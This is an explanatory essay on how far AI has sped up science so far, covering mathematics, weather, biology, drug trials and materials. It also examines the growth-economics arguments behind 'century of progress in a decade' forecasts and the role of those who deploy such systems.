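# The long-run consequences of AI-accelerated science, and how far they depend on those who deploy it

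## What is being forecast, and who decides how it is used?

In AI-accelerated research, artificial intelligence systems do or direct enough of the work to change how fast results arrive. Scientists have used computers to help with discovery since the 1960s. The present excitement comes mostly from large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which engineers can now equip with tools and set to work on a research problem for hours or days. Governments and companies have set targets for this research. The United States launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. The Department of Energy (2025) intends the mission to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering" within a decade. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects much more, a "compressed 21st century" in biology and medicine.

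### Three claims

People who discuss these forecasts often treat three claims as one. The most modest is that AI will speed up discovery. Two winners of the 2026 Nobel Prize in medicine think AI can lead to discoveries if researchers use it as a tool and do not rely on it entirely, according to Digital Journal's *AI can be new beginning for science, say Nobel medicine laureates* (2026).

A much bolder claim is that the speed-up will be very large. If the pace of American science rose steadily until it had doubled after ten years, those ten years would yield about fourteen years' worth of progress at the old pace, far short of a century's worth. Evidence that comfortably supports the Genesis target could therefore still leave Amodei's forecast looking far-fetched.

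Ross King, who holds posts at Cambridge and at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, is among those who argue that the consequences of faster science depend on who directs it. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), he says AI could open advanced research to small universities or could equally create "a new scientific aristocracy" of a few states, companies and universities. He thinks policy and the design of institutions will determine which happens.

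These claims need separate evidence. A faster drug screen shows that AI can speed up discovery, but it is weak evidence for a tenfold acceleration and doesn't show whether anyone can steer the results. A person can also accept one claim without accepting the others. They may expect a century of progress in a decade but doubt that anybody will be in control, or expect only a small speed-up and still care a great deal about who directs it.

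The pace of science, or how quickly reliable results arrive, is also distinct from its direction, or which questions receive effort. King would measure pace by the reliable knowledge produced with a given amount of time, money and material, since a million software agents proposing hypotheses may only lengthen the queue for laboratory tests. A country could double the speed of its battery research without changing its work on tropical diseases.

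The Genesis Mission's stated target is about the pace of research, but someone still had to choose the projects. The awards in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) include a simulated twin of a fusion device, software for managing geothermal reservoirs, better ways of extracting rare-earth elements, and calculations in fundamental particle physics. Another funder with the same computers might have chosen quite different projects.

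### Kinds of system

"AI for science" covers very different machines, and King sorts them by how much of the research process each one takes over.

A predictive model makes one type of prediction. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. A public database holds its predictions for more than 200 million proteins. People choose the problem, the training data and the measure of success, and they decide what to do with the predicted shapes.

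A research assistant works under close human direction, helping with tasks such as searching the literature, writing code or analysing data. One example is Claude for Life Sciences, a set of connectors and skills that Anthropic built around its model Claude and describes in *How scientists are using Claude to accelerate research and discovery* (2026).

An agentic research system carries out computational projects of many steps. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) defines an agent as a system based on a language model, with a goal and the tools to pursue it. The company's Co-Scientist runs a group of agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them, rank them and try again. In 2024 the microbiologist José Penadés gave it a problem about how antibiotic resistance spreads. Within two days, its top-ranked answer was the one his laboratory had spent most of a decade working out through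 its own experiments and had not yet published.

In a self-driving laboratory, software picks an experiment, robots run it, and the software uses the measurements to pick the next one. A-Lab makes inorganic materials this way, using computed predictions and recipes from the literature. Its designers fixed the search space and the goal in advance, as is typical for these laboratories. Such a laboratory can find a better battery material without producing an explanation of why it is better.

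An AI Scientist tries to explain why things happen. With some stated degree of autonomy, it forms hypotheses, plans and runs experiments or computations, interprets the results and revises its conclusions. King's example is Adam, a robotic system that he and his colleagues built to study yeast. Adam worked within one narrow area of biology. It stored background knowledge and rival hypotheses in formal logic, chose growth experiments that could distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robots, and then adjusted the probability of each hypothesis.

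A system's name is a poor guide to how autonomous it is. A 2024 program called The AI Scientist writes complete machine-learning papers, but King classes it as an agentic system because it works entirely in software. Researchers also disagree about how to classify these systems. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes four levels of AI: oracle, assistant, autonomous partner and, in future, architect of new scientific methods. It classes Robin, a system that proposed a new use for an existing drug, as an autonomous partner, while King lists Robin as semi-automated because its physical experiments needed people. When a company announces an "autonomous" discovery, it helps to ask who picked the problem, supplied the key idea and repaired the mistakes.

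King's own scale of autonomy makes those questions explicit. It measures human intervention, not the quality of the results, so a system at level 3 may find something important while one at level 5 produces trivial results.

| Level | What the system does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calculations or searches on request | Question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1 | One bounded task, such as analysing a dataset | The task, the inputs and the meaning of the result |
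| 2 | Several linked tasks, including proposals for experiments | The research programme, with repeated intervention |
| 3 | Full cycles of experiment and analysis within a set question | The objective, the available actions and the limits |
| 4 | A research programme within a broad field, including its subsidiary questions | High-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5 | The choice of important problems and the invention of new concepts and methods | Nothing within the process of discovery itself |

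The highest useful level on this scale depends partly on the subject. In mathematics, a computer can check a candidate answer at almost no cost, often as soon as it appears. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Laboratories have confirmed several findings from AI systems, but Zitnik judges that the whole loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is "still often anecdotal".

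### From DENDRAL to language-model agents

AI has been used in science since the 1960s. During that decade and the next, a Stanford team led by the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg built DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometry data, which record how a substance breaks into fragments. It combined a chemist's rules of thumb with a search through possible structures, and it performed at the level of an expert within its speciality. A companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, learned such rules from examples, and later programs rediscovered known scientific laws from tables of numbers. All these programs worked on data that others had collected. That changed in 1990, when Jan Żytkow and colleagues put an AI system in direct control of laboratory equipment, so that it could make the observations it needed.

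King had the idea of automating the entire cycle in the late 1990s. He gives the chronology in a Robohub interview, *What I've learned from 25 years of automated science* (2026). In 2004 his group showed that a machine could perform each step of the scientific method separately. In 2009 Adam combined the steps and discovered new facts about yeast metabolism, which the researchers verified by hand. Its successor Eve, which the group described in 2015, searched for drugs by using each round of screening to determine the next. King regards Adam as the first machine to discover new science on its own and Eve as the model for today's self-driving laboratories. These are claims about his own inventions, though the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano also describes Adam as the first closed-loop system for scientific discovery.

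By King's account, little happened for years afterwards. The financial crisis had made Britain's research councils cautious, and they favoured proposals that promised an early economic return over the most exciting ones. King could not get funding, and few others were interested until AI in general became prominent, especially after 2017. This account relies on King's memory of his own grant applications, but it suggests that funders had some influence over when the technology arrived.

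AlphaFold made AI-accelerated science famous. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, an award that the journal editorial *Editor's view* treats as a turning point in how people make discoveries. In 2023 Coscientist, a language-model agent system unrelated to Google's Co-Scientist, planned chemical reactions, read the instrument manuals, wrote the code for the robots and ran the experiments. By September 2026 Anthropic was crediting a system of 950 Claude agents with a discovery in molecular biology. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026), an article in the magazine's Japanese edition, describes the dispute that followed. AI companies now present their systems as discoverers in their own right, while critics answer that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing stock of tools, and that AI is one of those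 tools.

### The Nobel Turing Challenge

After a workshop in London in February 2020, Kitano (2021) proposed a formal goal for the field in *Nobel Turing Challenge*: to develop AI Scientists that can carry out research autonomously, make major discoveries and "win a Nobel Prize by 2050". The prize symbolizes the level he has in mind. He wants a steady flow of discoveries, so a single lucky one would not count.

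Kitano divides the task into two parts. The first is to build a machine that does highly autonomous research at scale. He imagines it testing enormous numbers of hypotheses without first selecting those that look important, expecting that some will prove to be. The second is to build a machine that chooses strategically what to study and can explain to people the value of its results and their implications for society.

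That second ambition concerns the direction of science as well as its pace. King, who also works on the Challenge, is content for a machine to generate its own scientific questions within a field. But he considers whether an objective is good for society to be a political and ethical decision, and he wants people to keep making it. He is optimistic about timing. In April 2026 he told Robohub that language models had made the 2050 goal much more likely, though he doubted they would be enough by themselves, and by August he was calling progress "ahead of schedule".

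### Who the deployers are

A deployer is an organisation that chooses what an AI research system works on, who may use it and under what limits. It need not have built the system. Different kinds of deployer control different things.

AI companies decide which of a model's abilities to release, to whom and at what price. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, in August 2026 Anthropic was blocking protein design on Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model, while it built a system to give vetted users access. Protein design is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can help make medicines or biological weapons. A company's safety rule therefore determined which biologists could use the best available tool for an ordinary task.

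Drug and materials firms choose which diseases or products to pursue, what to patent and what to publish. King worries particularly about patents, because a wealthy firm could use AI to generate and screen huge numbers of molecules, then claim exclusive rights over whole regions of chemistry.

Governments set national priorities and control public data, secrecy and much of the expensive equipment. The Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) names six priority fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science, and semiconductors. It makes the Secretary of Energy responsible for vetting users, setting rules on classified data and setting policies on who owns inventions from AI-directed experiments. Armed forces and security agencies can also keep results secret. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris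 Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists national security, energy and discovery science as the three purposes for which officials picked the first projects.

Public and private research funders decide what to pay for, which with AI increasingly includes computing time and laboratory capacity as well as salaries. Google DeepMind urges them to buy scientists access to agents, prepare datasets for agents to use and expand the laboratories that test AI-generated ideas. DeepMind supplies agents, so it stands to benefit from this advice. The money may have to be taken from other uses. In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Darío Gil, the official in charge of Genesis, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to it.

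Universities and research institutes are closest to the laboratory work. They hire and train the scientists, and they can refuse to run an experiment. King proposes that, before switching on a system, each institution write down who may authorise each class of experiment, who can suspend the system and who is responsible for failures.

In practice these roles overlap. Anthropic is a core partner in the Genesis Mission and also gives researchers free credits to use its models. Google DeepMind runs a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London. When a university biologist uses a commercial model for work funded by a federal grant, the government has chosen the field, the company can block the request, and the university can forbid the experiment. It may therefore be hard to say which of them decided on the result. King argues that responsibility should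 follow control, knowledge of the risk, the ability to prevent harm and formal duty.

### Intentions, governance choices and determinism

A deployer's intentions are the goals it is trying to achieve, which can differ from its stated aims and from the results. A drug company might say it wants to cure a disease, mainly intend to defend a profitable patent, and end up with a molecule that helps patients with some other condition.

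Governance choices are decisions and rules about access, safeguards, priorities, timing and the sharing of benefits. Deployers make some of them, and legislators, regulators or courts impose others. Examples include Anthropic's block on protein design and the list of priority fields in the Genesis order. The same rule can serve different intentions. A company might restrict a tool to prevent misuse, to keep it from competitors, or both.

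Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along a largely fixed course and that this course largely settles how societies turn out. A person can accept either claim without the other. Inventions might arrive in a more or less fixed order while societies remain free to use them very differently. Or a few early decisions might determine which technologies arrive, after which societies have little choice about living with them. Someone who accepts both claims can believe every forecast of acceleration and still regard the Genesis priority list as a detail that affects which country reaches a given technology first and not much else.

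## How much has AI sped up science so far?

AI has sped up some fields much more than others. In 2026, it settled decades-old questions in fields where a computer can check the results. The gains so far are smaller and much harder to measure when every test needs a laboratory or a patient.

### What to count

Scientific progress has no agreed unit, so people count proxies for it. Papers are the easiest to count and probably the least informative. In a study of 41 million papers, Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, but a tool that makes writing easier would raise that number even if nobody learned anything. A proof is better evidence because it settles a question permanently, although some questions matter to very few people.

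A drug approval shows that the drug works in patients, but it comes a decade or more after the research behind it, so this year's approvals mostly reflect how laboratories worked in the 2010s. Productivity growth, the rise in what an economy produces from the same labour and capital, is closer to what most people care about. But it takes even longer to respond to advances in science, and it also depends on education, management and much else.

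These measures can all be accurate and still disagree. A real acceleration might appear in proofs in 2026, in approved drugs in the mid-2030s and in productivity statistics later still. Paper counts could rise immediately even if science hasn't sped up.

Even a good count needs to be compared with what the same people would have done without AI, and few researchers have made that comparison. On Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours*, a speaker who enjoys using the new tools complained that people talk about accelerating science "without trying to rigorously run tests". Asking scientists how much faster they feel is a poor substitute. In 2025 the research organisation METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Afterwards, the programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are far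 better, so the slowdown is out of date, but there is little reason to think people now judge their own speed any better.

### Mathematics and computer science

The strongest evidence comes from mathematics, and most of it is only a few months old. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. In August the company released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, whose results each settled or substantially advanced a long-standing problem. OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per problem. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without making progress.

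OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. No mathematician could attempt that many problems, though 9% would be a disappointing rate for one who had chosen each problem with care. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

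About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the program, explains that a proof Lean accepts does establish the formal statement in the code, but somebody still has to confirm that this statement is the one the paper is about. The post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

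Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had promised only that each of these papers came with some Lean code. The three manuscripts it withdrew the next day had no Lean code. A sign error broke the argument in one of them, and the other two depended on that manuscript.

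One of the October papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, and this one has a Lean certificate. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the accuracy of a standard approximation method is as hard as finding the best answer. Quanta Magazine reported in *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) that three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own while rumours of the AI proof were going round.

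Matrix multiplication allows a rough numerical comparison with the earlier pace of research. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. By 1990 it stood at 2.376, and over the next 34 years it fell only to 2.371. OpenAI's October paper lowered it to 2.25, a drop almost thirty times as large as the one over those 34 years. On 24 November the company released a proof that no method can do better. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), was more shocked by this second result because he had thought such a proof might be nearly as hard as settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his field. Many of his colleagues had been confident that the true exponent was 2.

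However, the exponent describes what happens as the tables grow without limit, so a lower one may not speed up any calculation that people run. The thirtyfold figure also compares AI with a period when mathematicians were extracting the last gains from one approach.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it concerns the zeros of a function that governs the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. Unlike OpenAI's single prompts, the work took months of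 repeated, expert-guided effort with Claude, according to a description relayed in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

Expectations of AI have risen almost as fast as its results have improved. Aaronson mentions a new theorem about quantum computing that Yupan Liu proved with AI's help. It would have ranked among the top results in complexity theory in 2025, but in November 2026 Aaronson had to remind himself that it had happened.

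Human understanding has not kept up. Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that when the October papers appeared, people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for most of her career but found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematics has sped up more than ever before if the aim is to find out which statements are true, but much less so far if the aim is for people to understand why they are true. Aaronson thinks catching up could take years.

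The gains were also slow to reach ordinary mathematicians. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 of them, conducted before the October release. A fair number said AI had helped their own research, but only in limited ways. The most spectacular results have come from AI companies using models not yet available to outsiders.

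Computers can also check many claims about flaws in software. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that reports of security vulnerabilities rose dramatically from 2025 to 2026, both in individual projects such as Firefox and in national databases. Most of the extra reports for cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used internet software projects, credit AI. Elsewhere, only a small share of the extra reports explicitly do. The more severe categories of flaw generally grew less, and the number of flaws known to have been used in attacks grew much less than the total, so the rise in the total overstates how much the discoveries matter.

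### Weather

Weather forecasting suits AI because forecasters find out within days whether a prediction was right, and have decades of records for training models. Conventional models calculate the physics of the atmosphere step by step on supercomputers. Google DeepMind's hurricane model was trained on past weather and records of thousands of storms, and it produces a range of possible tracks for each new storm.

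The model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, AFP reported in November 2026. The meteorologist Michael Lowry compared the model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the season up to 6 September 2026. It predicted storms' paths better, by as much as 30% five days ahead, and predicted their strength about as well.

An extra day is a large gain in this field. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) estimated in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* that forecasts had been gaining about one day of useful range per decade. Their figure covers weather in general, so it is only a rough guide to hurricanes, but it suggests that AI delivered something like ten years of ordinary progress in a few years. This may be a one-time gain. It also differs from a discovery, because a better forecast can save lives without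 meteorologists learning anything new about why storms behave as they do.

### Biology

AlphaFold shows how much the size of a speed-up depends on which step one measures. Before AlphaFold 2, finding a protein's shape could take a laboratory months or years, and laboratories had found fewer than 200,000 structures in half a century. AlphaFold's database holds about a thousand times as many predicted structures.

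The effect on what biologists produced was far smaller. An Innovation Growth Lab analysis, publicised by Google DeepMind in 2025, found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. That figure may overstate AlphaFold's effect, since energetic laboratories were probably quicker to adopt it. Biologists also still need experiments. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data and concluded that the predictions are best treated as hypotheses. About 10% of even the most confident predictions contained errors serious enough to make the affected parts useless for designing a drug.

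Newer systems try to speed up the choice of hypothesis. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Gottweis and colleagues tested Google's Co-Scientist on three biomedical problems. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, it suggested drugs developed for other purposes, and several of them suppressed leukaemia cells in a dish at doses realistic for patients. For liver fibrosis, or scarring, it suggested three types of protein to target. Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford tested drugs against each type on small lumps of lab-grown human liver tissue, and the drugs for two of the three types reduced the scarring. Two drugs that Peltz chose himself did not work.

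Co-Scientist's two-day success on the third test, José Penadés's antibiotic-resistance problem, is less striking than it first looks. New Scientist reported in 2025 that an earlier paper from his group had already contained an important piece of the answer, and Penadés agreed that the pieces had been published separately and that the system had put them together. It also makes little sense to compare the two days with the laboratory's work over most of a decade, which included finding the right question and doing the experiments that showed the answer was true. Co-Scientist was given the question and did no experiments. An outside expert told the magazine that the liver drugs were not new ideas either, because researchers already knew they worked against fibrosis.

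Ghareeb and colleagues, also in *Nature* in 2026, described Robin, a group of agents from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse. They used it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature, proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do this. People tested the drugs, and Robin analysed the results and proposed a second batch. The best drug in that batch was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. The project took about two and a half months from the first idea to a finished manuscript, which is very fast. But so far the evidence that ripasudil helps comes only from cells, and many treatments that work in cells fail in people.

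### Drugs in human trials

Rentosertib has gone further than most AI-designed drugs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule that blocks it. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually destroys the lungs. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients in China took either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo lost an average of 20 millilitres.

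This result is encouraging because patients with the disease normally get worse. But each group had only about 18 people and the trial was mainly meant to test safety, so a larger trial could easily find a smaller effect or none. Insilico took about 18 months to go from choosing the target to having a molecule ready for safety studies, which probably saved it a year or two. The trials themselves took years, as they do for any other drug.

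Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) examined how AI-discovered drugs have performed in clinical trials. Of 24 molecules that had completed phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, 21 had succeeded, compared with a usual rate of 40% to 65%. Of the ten that had completed phase 2, where researchers start to find out whether a drug works, four had succeeded, which is about normal. The samples are very small, and companies may have picked easy targets first. The results fit the idea that AI is already good at designing molecules the body tolerates but has not yet been shown to identify which biological targets are worth pursuing, and wrong targets are a major reason why drugs fail.

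A few candidates are further along. In December 2025 Takeda announced that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, had succeeded in phase 3, the last stage before a company applies for approval. Its designers relied heavily on simulations of molecular physics as well as machine learning, so people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug. Others have failed. Recursion, another company built around AI, dropped its most advanced drug in 2025 after early signs of benefit faded. By the end of that year, no regulator had approved a drug designed by generative AI.

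### Materials

In 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that A-Lab, its robotic laboratory, had made 41 new inorganic materials in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. That rate, more than two a day, would have been extraordinary.

Other chemists soon disputed it. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray measurements and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. The predictions described crystals in which each type of atom sits in its own set of positions. In real crystals, similar atoms often share positions at random, and the critics judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds. They also found that the software had interpreted many of the measurements badly. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, replied that a person could analyze the measurements better, and that the aim had been to show what an autonomous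 laboratory could achieve.

The critics seem to have the stronger argument about novelty. A-Lab mixed powders, heated them and adjusted its recipes with little human help, so it sped up making materials. The disputed step was identifying what it had made, and an automated laboratory that does this badly can produce errors much faster than one run by people.

### The paper that MIT disowned

In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It appeared to supply the comparison that other evidence lacked. The paper described a large American company that had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing materials, introducing it to teams in random order. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and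 the company's new product prototypes rose by 17%. The best scientists supposedly gained far more than the weakest, and 82% of scientists reported less satisfaction with their work.

These numbers were attractive because they covered the effect from laboratory research through to products and were large but not absurd. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two of MIT's most prominent economists, praised the work, and it spread quickly through newspapers and discussions of AI policy.

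In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials research brought doubts about the study to Acemoglu and Autor, who could not resolve them and took the matter to MIT. In May the university announced that it had no confidence in the source or reliability of the data or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn and said that the author was no longer at MIT. The university cited student privacy and did not publish its findings, so outsiders still do not know exactly what was wrong.

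For about six months, one of the most quoted estimates of AI's effect on research, from the MIT paper, was based on data that almost nobody else had seen. The A-Lab claim was easier to correct because its team had published the measurements, so any chemist could check them. Company figures on how much AI has sped up their own laboratories may well be right, but like the MIT paper's estimate, they are usually based on data that outsiders can't check.

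### How large is the acceleration?

The evidence supports very different answers for different fields, and some of the estimates below are only rough.

| Field | Measured speed-up so far |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | On precisely stated problems, decades of progress within months; much less in human understanding |
| Finding software flaws | A sharp rise in reports within a year; a much smaller rise in flaws that attackers use |
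| Hurricane forecasting | About one extra day of warning, perhaps a decade of ordinary progress |
| Protein structure | Roughly a thousandfold in predicted shapes; at most about 40% in users' new experimental structures |
| Choosing biomedical hypotheses | Days or weeks for a step that can take months; no reliable figure for finished discoveries |
| Drug development | Perhaps a year or two saved before trials; no measured effect on approvals |
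| New materials | No reliable figure |

Mathematics is the only one of these fields that now seems to be advancing faster than a century of progress in a decade. Amodei's forecast is about biology and medicine, where the measured gains are much smaller. These smaller gains don't refute the forecast, because drugs designed with the models of 2026 will not finish their trials for years. For now, the case for a century of medical progress in a decade has to rest mainly on arguments about what future systems will be able to do.

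## How do forecasters get to a century of progress in a decade?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the most explicit argument for a century of progress in a decade, applying a standard equation from the economics of growth to technology as a whole. Amodei bases his narrower forecast on how past discoveries in biology and medicine came about.

### How fast research effort could grow

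Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, doubling roughly every 18 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that AI research effort could grow about 25-fold a year if trends continued, doubling every two and a half months or so. Larger training runs and better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed to run a model of any given ability about tenfold each year, and the stock of hardware for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let developers run about 25 times as many copies each year.

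Growth this fast makes little difference while AI does only a small share of the work. Suppose AI does 1% of the world's research thinking, and its contribution grows 25-fold each year. Total research effort is up by 28% after one year and is more than seven times its starting level after two.

MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore concentrate on the decade after parity, the point at which AI contributes as much research effort as all human researchers combined. They think AI will probably get there within two decades and quite possibly within a few years. In their conservative case, AI's research effort then grows fivefold a year rather than continuing to grow 25-fold. This case assumes that training runs have already stopped growing for lack of electricity and that AI's help with AI research sets off no runaway improvement, but that efficiency still improves 2.5-fold a year and the amount of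 hardware for running models doubles. Over ten years, AI's research effort grows by a factor of about ten million.

This calculation treats more copies of a model as more researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises models of AI research that count this way, because they imply that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. More copies do more of the work that a model can already do, but they don't necessarily enable it to do new kinds of work. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people may disagree with them here, but they think counting copies understates the growth, because developers could use the same gains to make each model smarter.

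### The idea production function

More effort does not bring proportionally more progress. To convert one into the other, MacAskill and Moorhouse use an idea production function, an equation linking research effort and the existing level of technology to the rate of technological progress:

growth of A = α S^λ A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, which economists infer from productivity. Its growth is the proportional increase each year. S is research effort, measured in equivalent human researchers. The constant α (alpha) sets how productive research is overall. The exponents λ (lambda) and β (beta) stand for two kinds of diminishing returns.

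The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work, which economists call "stepping on toes". When more people work on the same problems at once, some of them do the same work. With λ at 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times faster.

The exponent β represents "fishing out", the tendency of ideas to get harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the effective number of researchers has grown roughly twentyfold since 1930, while technology has kept advancing at about the same rate. In their best-known example, the computer chip industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of components on a chip every two years or so. For the whole economy, they estimate β at 3.1 if researchers never duplicate each other's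 work. If λ is 0.75, duplication explains part of the decline in research productivity, and their estimate falls to 2.4.

These numbers reproduce the past fairly well. Technology grows at a steady rate when the gain from extra researchers offsets the growing difficulty of the problems, which means λ times the growth rate of S equals β times the growth rate of A. With 4% more researchers each year, A grows by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year, and is about 3.5 times as high after a century. In this model, a "century in a decade" means the same 3.5-fold rise in ten years.

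To make progress ten times faster immediately, S^0.75 has to be ten times as large, so research effort (S) has to jump about 21.5-fold. Ideas then also become harder to find at ten times the rate. To keep up, effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. Together, the two increases multiply effort by about 620, and MacAskill and Moorhouse give a figure of 600-fold or more. Without the initial jump, effort would have to roughly double every year.

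Their conservative case has a ten-million-fold rise, far more than a century of progress in a decade would require. They calculate that technology would end the decade at about 50 times its starting level, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the old rate.

The conclusion does not depend much on the exact value of λ. The same two steps would require a rise of about 2,900-fold if λ were 0.5 and about 290-fold if it were 1. The higher value may suit AI better. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that about half of the apparent duplication effect comes from a growing research workforce taking in less able people, which would not happen with copies of a model. The value of β does not affect the required rise, because it slows the old and fast paths equally.

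The shape of the curve matters much more. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a version that the economist Phil Trammell suggested, in which the growth rate of A is θ ln(S), where θ is a constant. Each tenfold rise in effort then adds the same amount to the growth rate. The idea is that AI researchers would first take the tasks that many can do in parallel, after which extra researchers could do little except wait for experiments to finish. In this version, a ten-million-fold rise in effort over the decade makes progress only about 13 times faster by the end. If effort climbs steadily, progress over the whole decade averages about seven times its old speed.

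| Rise in research effort over ten years | Progress in those ten years |
|---|---|
| About 1.5-fold (4% a year) | 10 years' worth |
| About 600-fold | 100 years' worth |
| Ten-million-fold | More than 300 years' worth |
| Ten-million-fold, logarithmic version | About 70 years' worth, even if ideas get no harder to find |

MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that under the logarithmic version "the case no longer seems clear". The historical data are weak evidence for which curve is right, because they cover a twentyfold rise in effort over about ninety years and the forecast extrapolates from them to a ten-million-fold rise in ten years.

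MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine did not advance. That fits badly with a model calibrated on productivity, because an economy that gets 3.5 times as much from the same labour and capital needs better factories, farms and hospitals, and new theorems alone would not be enough.

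### Amodei's compressed 21st century

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei forecasts the five to ten years after the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, which he thought could come as early as 2026. He uses the term for a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, able to direct laboratory work, and running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

He thinks that more than half of all progress in biology comes from a very small number of discoveries, about one a year. Most are methods for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing, new kinds of microscope, CRISPR gene editing and mRNA vaccines.

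According to Amodei, the main limit on the rate of these discoveries is a shortage of talented, creative researchers. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Some could have come much sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many successful projects were small and looked unpromising at first, so huge budgets can't have been essential. Because most of these discoveries don't depend on each other, a large population of AI researchers could pursue many at once.

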